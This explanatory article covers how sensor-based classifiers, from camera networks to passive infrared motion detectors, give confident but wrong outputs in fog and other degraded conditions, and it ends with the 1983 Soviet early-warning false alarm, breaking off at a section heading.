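# Sensor-based classifiers in fog and other degraded conditions, and the risk of confident wrong outputs

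## What a classifier reports and what fog does to its input

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several categories. When the input comes from a sensor, the categories are usually things in the physical world. A burglar alarm's motion detector sorts its readings into "person" and "no person". The camera software in a car sorts parts of an image into categories such as pedestrians, vehicles and empty road. Many classifiers also output a confidence, the probability the program assigns to its answer.

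Engineers build and test most of these systems on clean signals. Fog, glare, dirt on a lens or a failing part can weaken the signal until the reading carries little information about the scene. The system normally still outputs categories, sometimes with high confidence, and nothing in the output shows that the signal was weak. A result of "no person, 97%" computed from a picture of fog looks the same as one computed from a picture of an empty road. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) makes the same point about car cameras in bad weather, where a missed object "leaves no trace at run time".

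### From scene to category

Light from an object passes through the air to a sensor, which converts it into numbers. For a camera, these are brightness values, one for each pixel and colour. The classifier is a mathematical function of those numbers alone, so two scenes that produce the same numbers get the same answer. Image classifiers are usually neural networks, in which the function is a long chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear step. The last layer gives one score per category.

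In training, people label many examples with the correct category, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label. The result is in effect a map that assigns every possible input to a category, with boundaries between the categories. Dense training examples fix the position of a boundary. A boundary may also run through a region with no examples, but its position there is only a by-product of the fit elsewhere.

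The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Raw scores can be negative and need not add up to one, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, so softmax takes the exponential of each score, which is always positive, and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_i = exp(o_i) / [exp(o_1) + … + exp(o_K)]

Here o_i is the score for category i and K is the number of categories. Suppose a network scores "person" at 4, "vehicle" at 1 and "empty road" at 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Now subtract 10 from every score, which leaves −6, −9 and −10. All three categories now score badly, as might happen with an image that resembles nothing in the training set, yet the probabilities come out exactly as before, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. (Some methods for detecting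 unfamiliar input go back to the raw scores for this reason.)

The probabilities sum to one by construction, and none can go to "I cannot tell" because it is not one of the categories. The nearest substitute is an even spread, but a program that picks the top category still gives a definite answer, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) attributes to the same constraint the familiar error in which an input that belongs to none of the known categories can still get a high probability for one of them. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes softmax as dividing the whole space of inputs among a fixed set of classes, including huge regions from which nobody collected an example.

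A designer can let the program decline to answer, which is usually called abstention or a reject option. The idea goes back at least to 1970. In the simplest version, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) sets out, the designer adds a label meaning "no answer", and the program gives that label whenever its highest probability falls below a threshold. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons to abstain. The first is ambiguity, where the categories overlap and the input fits more than one. The second is novelty, where the input is too far from anything in the training data, and they list broken sensors among the causes. Fog can cause either. The threshold is only as reliable as the probabilities it is applied to, so it won't catch a wrong label that has a high probability.

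### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where Ŷ is the predicted category, Y is the true one and P̂ is the confidence.

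Nobody can check that condition exactly with finite data, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaged over the bins in proportion to how many predictions each one holds. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions about pictures of cats, dogs and toads, with five equal bins, of which the lowest two are empty:

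| Bin | Confidences | Correct | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.51, 0.58 | 1 of 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.63, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 3 of 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.92 | 2 of 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The ECE is 2/9 × 0.045 + 4/9 × 0.063 + 3/9 × 0.200, or about 0.104. Most of it comes from one picture of a dog that the model labelled "toad" with 0.92 confidence. In the middle bin, confidence is below accuracy, but this also raises the ECE because it is calculated from the size of each gap, regardless of direction.

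ECE is a rough measure. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine predictions give an ECE of 0.18, or 0.24 if the prediction at exactly 0.70 goes into the bin above. A large test set reduces this problem, but its overall ECE can hide poor calibration on a small share of images, which matters more for fog. Suppose one image in a hundred is foggy, and on those images the classifier averages 95% confidence and 50% accuracy. That 45-point gap can add at most 0.0045 to the overall ECE.

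Calibration depends on both the classifier and the inputs it receives. The correction methods that Guo and colleagues test all assume that the tuning data and the data in use come from the same source. Their work also gives a reason to expect poor calibration even on clean images. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can lower its training loss further by raising its confidence. How far confidence diverges from accuracy as images get worse has to be measured.

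### Two ways for an input to be unfamiliar

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use. An input that differs from the training data in this way is called out-of-distribution (OOD). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) illustrates two kinds of shift with a car whose vision system was trained to recognise cars by day. The system faces semantic shift when it encounters a bicycle, because the category is new, and covariate shift at night, when the categories are familiar but the images look different.

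Fog, glare and sensor faults are forms of covariate shift, like the night drive. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) puts sensor noise, blur and bad weather in this category. They call for a different response from an unknown kind of object, for which every answer on the classifier's list is wrong. In that case, the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that the model should make no prediction. For a pedestrian in fog, the correct answer is still on the list, and ideally the classifier would find it if the image allows.

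Fog doesn't quite fit the textbook definition of covariate shift, though, which requires the inputs to change while the relation between an input and its category stays fixed. A pale, blurry rectangle may nearly always be a wall in clear weather but may well be a lorry in fog. The definition mostly holds in light fog but fails in thick fog. The two kinds of shift can also occur together, when there is something unknown in the fog.

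### The standard fog model

Fog does two things to an image. It removes light on its way from the object to the camera, and it adds light of its own, because the droplets scatter daylight into the lens. Meteorologists call this second part airlight. A short formula covers both, and *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) adopts it as the standard model for adding artificial fog to street photographs:

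I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

I is the brightness of a pixel in the foggy image, and J is the brightness the same pixel would have in clear air. A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera, from 0 to 1. It depends on the distance d to the object and on the attenuation coefficient β, which measures how thick the fog is. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, still build on this formula and use a separate program to estimate d for every pixel.

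Weather reports give visibility in metres, and converting that into β requires a decision about when an object stops being visible. The physics goes back to Koschmieder, who showed in 1924 that an object's contrast against the horizon sky falls as exp(−βd). According to the WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization, he put the limit of human sight at 2% contrast, while other authors have proposed values from 0.77% up to 20%. The WMO itself works with 5%, and so do the automatic sensors at British weather stations, as the Met Office's *How we measure visibility* explains. The 2% convention gives β = 3.91/visibility and the 5% convention gives β = 3.00/visibility. For a visibility of 100 m, the surviving fractions are:

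| Distance to object | 2% convention (β = 0.039 per metre) | 5% convention (β = 0.030 per metre) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 68% | 74% |
| 25 m | 38% | 47% |
| 50 m | 14% | 22% |
| 100 m | 2% | 5% |
| 150 m | 0.3% | 1.1% |

An object 50 m away, half the stated visibility, has therefore lost about 86% of its contrast under the first convention. Comparing "100 m fog" between two experiments requires knowing which convention each one used.

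Suppose a dark coat with brightness 40 is in front of a wall with brightness 100, on a scale from 0 to 255, in fog with A = 200. At 50 m, where t = 0.14, the coat appears at about 177 and the wall at about 186. Both have moved most of the way to the colour of the fog, and the difference between them has shrunk from 60 to 8.5. The airlight adds the same amount to both, so it cancels and the difference is 60 times t. At 100 m the difference is 1.2, barely more than one step on the camera's scale.

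The model assumes that the fog is evenly thick and uses a single value of A for the whole image. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* notes that a single value is generally valid only by day. At night, headlights and street lamps shine into the droplets, so the added light varies across the image. The formula also does not account for water on the lens.

### Lost information and misread information

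As long as t is above zero, no information is lost in the formula itself, because anyone who knew A and t exactly could solve it for the clear image: J = [I − A·(1 − t)]/t. Information is lost because the camera adds random noise and rounds brightness to whole steps. Dividing by t magnifies those errors along with the picture, sevenfold at 50 m in the example and fiftyfold at 100 m.

The useful quantity is therefore the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the difference the sensor must detect divided by the size of its random fluctuations. With noise of 2 brightness units, the single-pixel ratio for the coat and wall starts at 30 and falls to about 4 at 50 m and 0.6 at 100 m. Averaging over 400 pixels cuts independent noise by a factor of 20 and raises the ratio at 100 m to 12, so a program could in principle still find the coat at a distance where a person sees almost nothing. At 200 m, even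 the average over 400 pixels has a ratio of only about 0.2, and a real coat would cover fewer pixels at that distance.

At some point the information is lost, and no classifier could recover it from the image. A defogging filter cannot restore it, because the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, rules out any gain in information from processing a signal. As Turgeman and Tirer (2025) explain in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, an ideal classifier choosing between two categories never makes fewer errors on processed data than on the raw data.

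Well before that point, a classifier can misread an image that still contains the information it needs. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested people and three well-known networks on the same pictures under twelve kinds of degradation, and people did better under nearly all of them. People had only the pixels to go on, so the pictures must still have held enough information. The networks date from the mid-2010s, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current systems. Misreading can arise because a decision boundary that suits one kind of degradation is in the wrong place for another. In the same study, training a network on isolated black and white pixels did not make it robust to uniform noise over the whole picture, and training on uniform noise did not make it robust to isolated pixels.

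Processing can help when a classifier misreads its input. Turgeman and Tirer also prove that, in their mathematical setting, a suitable clean-up step improves a classifier trained on any finite number of examples, even though the step adds no information. If a defogging filter improves a car's pedestrian detection, then the foggy images still contained the necessary information and the detector was misreading them. More varied training may fix that. If the fog has removed the information, the system needs a different sensor or has to abstain.

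It can be hard to tell from outside whether an image lacks the necessary information or the classifier failed to use it. A correct reading by a person or another program is good evidence that the information was there, unless it was a lucky guess. If every reader fails, that is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a better reader might succeed. Showing that it is gone requires calculating signal against noise from the physics, which is feasible for a simple sensor such as a motion detector but much harder for a camera.

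### What an ideal classifier does when the signal vanishes

The rule for combining evidence with prior knowledge, Bayes' theorem, settles what the confidence should be. For a detector with two categories it reads:

odds of "person" after the reading = odds before the reading × [P(reading if person) / P(reading if no person)]

As the signal fades, any given reading becomes equally likely with or without a person. The ratio in brackets approaches 1, leaving only the odds before the reading. An ideal classifier's confidence in each category therefore returns to that category's base rate, meaning how common it is in general. With two equally common categories, that is 50% each, and Turgeman and Tirer's formula for the error goes to one half. If the typical readings for the two categories lie four noise widths apart, the ideal classifier errs 2.3% of the time. At half the visibility distance,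 fog shrinks that separation to 14% of its original size, and the error rate rises to 39%.

Base rates are seldom equal. Suppose a person appears in 3 of every 100 frames from a car's camera. If the images were completely useless, an ideal classifier would output "no person, 97%" for every frame. Over many frames it would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would miss every pedestrian. Pavlovic gives a similar example, in which a model that answers "cat, 70%" to every picture has an ECE of zero if 7 in 10 pictures show cats. A classifier can therefore be both highly confident and well calibrated when its input contains no useful information. In fog, the relevant base rate is the one for foggy roads, where Mohamed and Huang note that there tend to be fewer pedestrians and vehicles than in clear weather.

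Standard training does not force real networks to behave this way. Dense fog turns every scene into nearly the same uniform grey image, and the network's category and confidence for that image are by-products of fitting other images. Still, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks' outputs often drift towards the base rates of their training data. Across eight datasets, the further the test inputs were from the training inputs, the closer the outputs came to the best single answer a network could give if it had to ignore its input. Kang and colleagues' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker internal signals, which shrink from layer to layer until the constants in the network dominate the output.

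Kang and colleagues also used the drift to get networks to abstain, by training them to predict a reward for each possible action: +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering then has a positive expected reward only above 80% confidence. With ten equally common categories, a blind guess has an average reward of −3.5, so a network that falls back on its best constant answer will abstain. The drift has exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network, and the researchers cannot yet fully explain when it is reliable.

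## A passive infrared motion detector that loses its signal

A passive infrared (PIR) motion detector switches on lights, opens doors and sets off burglar alarms. It receives the heat radiation that people and animals give off, emits nothing itself, and has two outputs, "movement" and "no movement". It does so little processing that an engineer can calculate the effect of a lost signal almost from the physics alone.

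### From body heat to an alarm

*PIRMedic* (Kashinath, Mohan and colleagues, 2021) divides the device into a lens, a heat-sensitive part and electronics. The lens, called a Fresnel lens, is a thin sheet of ridged plastic that gathers radiation from a wide area. Many designs also split the view into separate zones. One lens used in *PIR Sensor Characterization and a Novel Localization Technique using PIRs* (Narayana, Prasad and colleagues, 2015) has ten small lenses side by side, covering 97 degrees horizontally but only 4 vertically. Behind the lens, an optical filter blocks wavelengths outside the range typical of a human body, which *PIRMedic* gives as 5 to 10 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre), or ten to twenty times the wavelength of visible light.

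The radiation then reaches two pyroelectric elements, which produce an electric charge when their temperature changes. The manufacturer wires them in opposition, so that warming one gives a positive voltage and warming the other a negative one. A Google patent by Modi, Malhotra and colleagues (2020), *Method, apparatus and system for passive infrared sensor framework*, writes the reading at moment k as a difference of two sums:

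x_k = Σ x_k⁺(i) − Σ x_k⁻(j)

The first sum covers the zones that the lens focuses on the positive element, and the second covers the zones it focuses on the negative element. If the whole scene warms evenly, both sums rise together and the reading doesn't change. When a person walks across the view, one element warms before the other, so the voltage swings up and then down.

These voltages are tiny, and Narayana and colleagues had to amplify them several hundred times. A circuit called a comparator then checks the amplified voltage against a threshold and switches the output on or off. The comparator is the classifier. It has two categories and a single decision boundary, and its output shows only which side of that boundary the signal was on.

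Someone sitting still soon produces no signal, because nothing changes. Speed also affects the signal. With a PIR detector at a fixed distance, Narayana and colleagues measured a smaller signal at 10 km/h than at 1 km/h, because less heat lands on each element as the person passes. This doesn't quite fit the general rule in the *Perimeter Security Sensor Technologies Handbook* (1998), a guide for military and police planners, that most sensors that monitor an area detect faster movement more easily.

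### Thermal contrast

The detector can sense a person only if their radiation differs from that of the ground or wall behind them. Narayana and colleagues found that the signal is proportional to the temperature difference between the person and the surroundings, and recorded a much larger signal swing from someone walking when the surroundings were at 1°C than at 20°C.

Radiation in the band from 8 to 14 µm also rises faster than temperature, growing roughly as the fifth power of absolute temperature, according to the US Army study *Thermal Variation in Vegetated or Snow-Covered Background Scenes* (Peck, 1993). If a clothed person has an average surface temperature of 30°C, Peck's tabulated values give a radiance difference of 23.5 units from ground at 0°C, 9.0 from ground at 20°C, and zero from ground at 30°C. Grass at the study site reached 30 to 45°C on June days, so on a sunny morning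 the ground can warm past the person's surface temperature, leaving too little contrast to detect them for a while. In the afternoon the person may be cooler than the ground, which still gives a usable signal, but with the opposite sign.

A warm background also makes the detector noisier. A 1°C fluctuation in ground temperature changes the radiance by 0.64 units at 0°C and by 0.96 units at 30°C, which is 50% more.

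Rain weakens the contrast that reaches the detector, by an amount that depends on the number and size of the drops. It also makes the ground's radiation more uniform, because wet soil, grass and dead stalks all radiate much like water, and the sun cannot heat them strongly until they dry. Peck found that rain and snow generally left the background signal unchanged or made it steadier.

### Fog at thermal wavelengths

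Fog droplets absorb some heat radiation and scatter some out of its path. The loss follows the same exponential law as the loss of visible light, with an attenuation coefficient β that depends on the wavelength. A second US Army report, *Temporal Weather Impacts Upon Exterior Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ryerson and Peck, 1995), puts the loss of thermal contrast over 100 m at about 95% in heavy advection fog, which forms when warm, moist air moves over a cold surface. In light to moderate radiation fog, which forms as the ground cools on calm nights, the loss is about 25%.

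Klein and Dabas (2014), in *Relationship between optical extinction and liquid water content in fogs*, provide a more recent check. They took droplet sizes measured in fogs south of Paris and calculated the attenuation at a wavelength of 11 µm for twenty cases, from almost nothing up to 0.0136 per metre. These figures give the following fractions of thermal contrast that survive:

| Distance to person | Heavy advection fog (Ryerson and Peck) | Strongest Paris case (Klein and Dabas) | Light to moderate radiation fog (Ryerson and Peck) |
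|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 87% | 97% |
| 20 m | 55% | 76% | 94% |
| 50 m | 22% | 51% | 87% |
| 100 m | 5% | 26% | 75% |

The differences between fogs come partly from droplet size. A droplet much larger than the wavelength removes about twice the radiation that falls on its cross-section, whatever the wavelength. A droplet of similar size to the wavelength, or smaller, removes less. At 11 µm, Klein and Dabas use the approximation

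Q ≈ 0.31 × 2πr/λ

where r is the droplet's radius, λ is the wavelength and Q is the radiation removed, as a multiple of what falls on the cross-section. A droplet with a radius of 2 µm has a Q of about 0.35, and one of 10 µm about 1.8. For visible light both are close to 2. A fog of 2 µm droplets therefore weakens heat radiation about a sixth as strongly as it weakens light, while a fog of 10 µm droplets treats the two almost alike.

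Q times the droplet's cross-section grows as the cube of the radius, as the droplet's volume does, so attenuation at 11 µm depends mainly on how much liquid water the air holds. In two of the Paris cases, the water content differed by a factor of 2.7 and the attenuation at 11 µm by a factor of 2.3. At 4 µm, the wetter fog, which had larger droplets, was very slightly clearer.

Visibility in the ordinary sense is therefore a poor guide to what a PIR detector receives. Ryerson and Peck estimate that the radiation fog that removes 25% of thermal contrast over 100 m also removes about 60% of visual contrast. In the heavy advection fog, the two losses are similar, and visibility would be 100 m by the convention that sets its limit at 5% contrast.

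The table also shows that fog is mainly a problem for long-range detectors. Narayana and colleagues give the range of their sensors as 15 to 20 m, and at 20 m even the heavy fog leaves more than half the contrast. The contrast falls by nine tenths after 77 m of heavy advection fog, about 170 m of the strongest Paris case, or 800 m of the lighter radiation fog. Detectors that guard a long fence can operate over such distances.

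Ryerson and Peck warn that an intruder's contrast may fall below the alarm level in fog. They calculated the percentages from published attenuation coefficients. Because their report is unclassified, it gives no detection rates or counts of people the detectors missed. They also expect fewer nuisance alarms in fog, because it presents an even background. A nearby beam-break alarm fails in the opposite way. It sends a near-infrared beam to a receiver and sounds when something interrupts the beam, as thick fog does. The guards get a false alarm, but they learn that something is wrong. A PIR detector has no beam whose loss could trigger an alarm, so it goes silent in fog.

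### A worked example

Simple numbers show what this does to a classifier's confidence. They are illustrative and do not describe any real product. Suppose that in clear air a person gives a reading of 5 on average and an empty scene gives 0. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to both, and the two cases are equally likely. For noise with the usual bell-shaped distribution, Bayes' theorem gives the log-odds of "person" (the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "empty") after a reading x:

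log-odds = 5x − 12.5

The classifier switches from "empty" to "person" at x = 2.5, halfway between the two averages, where the log-odds are zero. In clear air it is wrong 0.6% of the time, and its confidence exactly matches how often it is right.

Now suppose fog cuts the person's signal from 5 to 0.5 while the noise stays at 1, and the classifier keeps using the same formula. For a typical person's reading of 0.5, the formula returns 2.5 − 12.5 = −10, so the classifier reports "empty" with more than 99.99% confidence. A classifier adjusted for the fog would use 0.5x − 0.125 and give a 53% probability of a person for the same reading. The unadjusted classifier misses about 98% of the people who walk past.

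Some sensors compensate for a weaker incoming signal with automatic gain, a circuit that raises the amplification. A gain of ten brings the person's average reading back to 5, but it also multiplies the noise by ten.

| | Clear air | Fog | Fog, gain of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reading for a person | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| People detected | 99.4% | 2.3% | 60% |
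| Empty scenes that set off the alarm | 0.6% | 0.6% | 40% |
| Outputs with at least 99% confidence | 94% | 90% | 93% |
| Correct answers among those | over 99.9% | 52% | 61% |

The fifth row is the troubling one. The share of highly confident outputs hardly changes from column to column, but the accuracy of those outputs drops almost to 50%. Someone who watched only the confidence would not notice the drop.

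The gain puts the decision boundary in the best place for the foggy signal, and 60% accuracy is the best any classifier can achieve on a single reading this weak. However, the gain also makes the classifier overconfident. For an amplified reading x′, the correct log-odds are 0.05x′ − 0.125, but the classifier still computes 5x′ − 12.5, which is 100 times too large. In general, the log-odds are too large by a factor equal to the square of the gain. A designer could correct for this by feeding the gain setting to the classifier, provided that the noise enters before the amplifier and the gain accurately reflects the loss of signal.

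That second condition is hard for a PIR detector to meet because it has no steady signal to measure. A quiet reading could mean fog or that nobody is there. A microwave sensor's receiver can measure the strength of the transmitted beam, but even then, Ryerson and Peck consider the later processing suspect once the loss exceeds what the automatic gain can make up.

#### The ROC curve

Lowering the threshold reduces missed people but increases false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the share of people detected against the share of empty scenes that set off the alarm, at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen reading with a person in view is higher than a randomly chosen reading from an empty scene. It is 1 when every reading with a person in view is higher than every reading from an empty scene,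 and 0.5 when the detector does no better than guessing.

The example detector's area under the ROC curve falls from 0.9998 in clear air to 0.64 in fog. Changing the gain doesn't affect this figure, because multiplying all the readings by ten leaves their order unchanged. No threshold makes the detector work well in fog either, because catching 90% of people would mean sounding the alarm for 78% of empty scenes.

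Averaging a hundred independent readings would cut the noise tenfold and restore the clear-air performance. But a person crosses the view in a few seconds, and the detectors in the Army study responded best to changes at about one cycle per second, so a detector cannot take a hundred independent readings of the same intruder.

Intruders are also rare. If a person is present for 1% of the readings and the threshold stays where it was, 62% of alarms are real in clear air, compared with 1.5% in fog with the gain turned up. The *Perimeter Security Sensor Technologies Handbook* advises guards to respond to every alarm as if it were valid, since they usually cannot tell the cause at once. With 66 false alarms for each real one, they would probably not keep doing this.

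The example is too pessimistic because it treats all the noise as arising inside the detector. Outdoors, much of the noise comes from the scene, and fog weakens that noise along with the signal. If most of a detector's noise came from warm grass behind the intruder, its signal-to-noise ratio would fall less than the example suggests, and increasing the gain would help more.

### Two detectors in a Vermont field

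Peck's field study shows how large that background noise can be. In October 1990 the Army's cold regions laboratory set up two long-range PIR detectors in a strip of grass at South Royalton, Vermont. They faced each other 50 m apart and pointed slightly downwards, so both covered mainly the ground between them. Each element received radiation from a strip about 50 m long and at most 25 cm wide.

From November 1991, a data logger sampled the voltage that controlled each detector's alarm eight times a second and stored the highest, lowest and average values for each half hour. Other instruments recorded sunshine, wind, and air and ground temperatures. Each detector gave an alarm when its voltage moved more than 0.5 V above or below its resting level, so voltages between about 3.1 and 4.1 V gave no alarm. The stored values therefore show how close each detector came to an alarm even when it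 gave none.

On 24 February 1992, snow covered the ground. The voltages stayed well inside the band all day, except when a person walking across set off both detectors and an animal passing at night set off the western one. Melting snow cannot get warmer than 0°C, so the sun does little to make its temperature uneven, and Peck rates midwinter snow as the best background.

By 10 April the snow had gone, and the ground was a mixture of dead grass, bare soil and new shoots, each heating and cooling at its own rate under broken cloud. Between 10:00 and 14:30 the eastern detector gave 3 alarms and the western one gave 90, although no person or animal had crossed. The surface reached about 30°C, and its temperature changed up to three times as fast as the snow's had in February.

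Sunshine seems to be the main cause, and the observations from 30 April support this. That morning the two detectors gave 7 and 58 alarms as the ground warmed. Soon after 13:00 the sky clouded over, the voltages dropped abruptly, and neither detector gave another alarm. Wind can add to the effect. On 23 June, gusts rippled grass that was hot at the tips and cool at the base, and all seven alarms that day came during the windy morning.

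The signal-to-noise ratio falls on the April days, as it does in fog, but the detector makes the opposite error. Fog weakens the signal, so a fixed threshold becomes too high and the detector misses people. The same threshold is too low when sun on patchy ground raises the noise, and the detector gives false alarms. Doubling the noise in clear air would raise the share of empty scenes that set off the alarm from 0.6% to 11%.

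Peck recommends watching the voltage itself and changing the sensitivity when the margin gets too small or, if the sensitivity must stay fixed, using the margin to judge each alarm. An alarm is probably an intruder if it comes alone on a calm day, but probably the weather if it comes among many near misses. This is sound advice for sunlit ground, though Peck notes that lowering the sensitivity may cause the detector to miss real intruders.

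The method works less well for fog. On a foggy day the voltage would be as flat as it was over the snow, and the detector would appear to have an excellent margin. Ryerson and Peck suggest that the same voltage can also show when a sensor has become too insensitive to detect an intruder. But that requires knowing how large an intruder's signal currently is, which fog changes. The signal's size could be estimated by occasionally testing the detector with a warm target at a known distance, or by measuring the fog separately at the right wavelengths.

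### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Some outdoor sensors were already changing their own alarm criteria in the 1990s, without any action by the guards. The Google patent describes a cheap way to do this indoors, where the usual nuisance is a heater or an air vent. A heater can produce a signal as strong as a person's, and a fixed threshold cannot separate them. Modi and colleagues therefore compute two numbers from each reading. The local one is its size, |x_k|. The global one is a running average of how much the signal has been jumping about:

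c_k = (1 − ε)·c_(k−1) + ε·|x_k − x_(k−1)|

The constant ε is small, so c changes slowly. It stays low when one person walks through and climbs when a heater keeps the signal jittering. A linear classifier, trained on recordings with and without human movement, combines c and the size of the reading into a score for "person". A larger reading raises the score and a higher c lowers it, so the detection threshold rises with the background noise. The calculation needs fewer than ten arithmetic operations per reading, few enough for a battery to last at least two years in one test version.

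In the patent's example, a conventional detector facing a heater in an empty room gives several false alarms and the new one gives none. The device can also message its owner that the view is unsuitable when c stays high for too long. This is a simple form of degradation detection, and the conditions in Vermont on 10 April would have triggered it. Fog probably wouldn't, because the measure was designed to detect too much signal, and a weakened signal jitters less, which lowers c.

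Adding more detectors is another option. Narayana and colleagues cut false alarms from 17.5% with a single sensor to 2.5% with a tower of several, in a test with an object moving at random. The *Perimeter Security Sensor Technologies Handbook* describes wiring two sensors so that both must respond before an alarm goes out, and cautions that this may lower the chance of detection. In the worked example, if the noise in the two sensors is independent, this wiring lowers the chance of detection only from 99.4% to 98.8% in clear air, but from 2.3% to 0.05% in fog without extra gain.

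A PIR detector can be paired with a microwave sensor, since Ryerson and Peck report that fog has a negligible effect on microwaves over the distances involved. But if both sensors must trigger to raise the alarm, the pair still misses whatever the PIR detector misses, however well the microwave sensor is working. Letting either sensor raise the alarm avoids this problem but adds their false alarms together.

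### Reading the signal before the comparator

A failing part can weaken the signal as much as fog can. Kashinath and colleagues built PIRMedic, a system that looks for such faults in the analogue voltage just before the comparator. They defined five classes of fault after talking to engineers and technicians who install and maintain these sensors. To see the effect of each, they placed a tampered sensor beside a healthy one and passed a hand in front of both once a minute for 15 minutes.

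| Fault | Example | Analogue signal in the hand test | On/off output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens dislodged | Cap knocked off or unglued | Every pass visible, more noise in between | Hand detected |
| Lens deformed | Puncture or dent | Smaller peaks | Hand detected |
| Lens covered | Dust, paper or tape | Peaks of varying height | Hand detected, until the dust gets thick |
| Optical filter damaged | Oil on the filter | Peaks present but very small | Hand missed |
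| Electronics | Short circuit | Flat line | Hand missed |

For the first three faults, the on/off output matched a healthy sensor's even though the sensor was already losing sensitivity. With the oily filter, the closest match to fog, every pass changed the voltage but none reached the threshold, so the output was the same as for an empty room. The voltage contained information that something was wrong, but the comparator discarded it.

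PIRMedic divides the detector's voltage signal into windows of 1,024 samples, about 50 seconds each, and describes each window using features such as its average level, its repetitiveness and the strength of its various frequencies. It uses the ten most informative of an initial 305 features. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then labels each window as healthy or as one of the fault classes.

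They also measured how far each fault shifts the distribution of frequencies, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Two healthy sensors differed by 0.09. The statistic was 0.33 for a deformed lens, 0.65 for an oily filter and 0.95 for an electronic fault, so the faults that hid the hand were also the easiest to tell from a healthy sensor.

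The field test ran for three months in a university lift, a building lobby and a coffee shop, using 15 sensors, five healthy and two with each class of fault. In the coffee shop, each of the three lens faults caused sensors to miss people in 26 to 35 of 226 time windows. PIRMedic distinguished healthy from faulty sensors with over 99% accuracy, and its overall accuracy in detecting and diagnosing faults ranged from 98 to 99%.

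The system is probably less accurate than those figures suggest. The 15 sensors in the field test appear to have also supplied the training data, and a classifier can learn the quirks of two oily sensors without learning what oil does in general. In addition, two thirds of the sensors were faulty, far more than in a normal building. If 1 in 100 were faulty and the system were right 99% of the time about both faulty and healthy sensors, half of its warnings would be false. Repeating the check over many windows would remove some of these false warnings, but only if the errors were independent between windows.

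All three sites were indoors, so the test provides no direct evidence about fog. A foggy signal should resemble the oily one, with small peaks of roughly normal shape, and PIRMedic might well flag it, perhaps with the wrong label. Someone would have to walk past first, because fog in front of an empty scene leaves a flat voltage with a little noise, much as clear air does. Another obstacle is that most commercial detectors give no easy access to the analogue voltage, although Kashinath and colleagues point out that it is usually available at a test point on the circuit board and that bringing it out would take one extra connector pin.

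## Two military errors: the 1983 Soviet missile alarm and a US Air Force targeting test

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computers of the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five American nuclear missiles in flight, at the highest reliability they could display. Sunlight probably caused the error, which was of the same kind as the false alarms in the Vermont field, where sunlight on patchy ground produced a signal in the motion detectors as large as an intruder's.

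### What the satellites looked for

The system's satellites were called Oko ("eye") and entered combat duty in 1982. According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), their sensors could detect a burning rocket motor against black space but not against the surface of the Earth. The satellites therefore had to watch the American missile fields from the side, looking along the edge of the globe from high above northern Europe, so that a missile would appear against space once it had climbed five or ten miles. Each satellite had this view for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four satellites.

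Clouds also reflect infrared sunlight, and the sideways view was supposed to reduce that problem. Light that leaves a low cloud at a shallow angle passes through a lot of air on its way to space, and water vapour and carbon dioxide in the air absorb most of it at certain infrared wavelengths.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that the arrangement backfired that night. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was in line with the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the sun beyond it. High clouds over the base would have been above most of the absorbing air. At that angle they could also have acted as mirrors, as a wet road does for a driver facing a low sun, and reflected far more light to the satellite than usual. On this account, the computer counted a new launch each time another cloud caught the light.

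Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, and it holds only if there were high clouds over Montana that day. In his history, Podvig says only that people later blamed software that could not handle reflections of the sun. The two explanations are compatible, since the clouds could have reflected the sunlight and the software could have misclassified it.

### What Petrov had to go on

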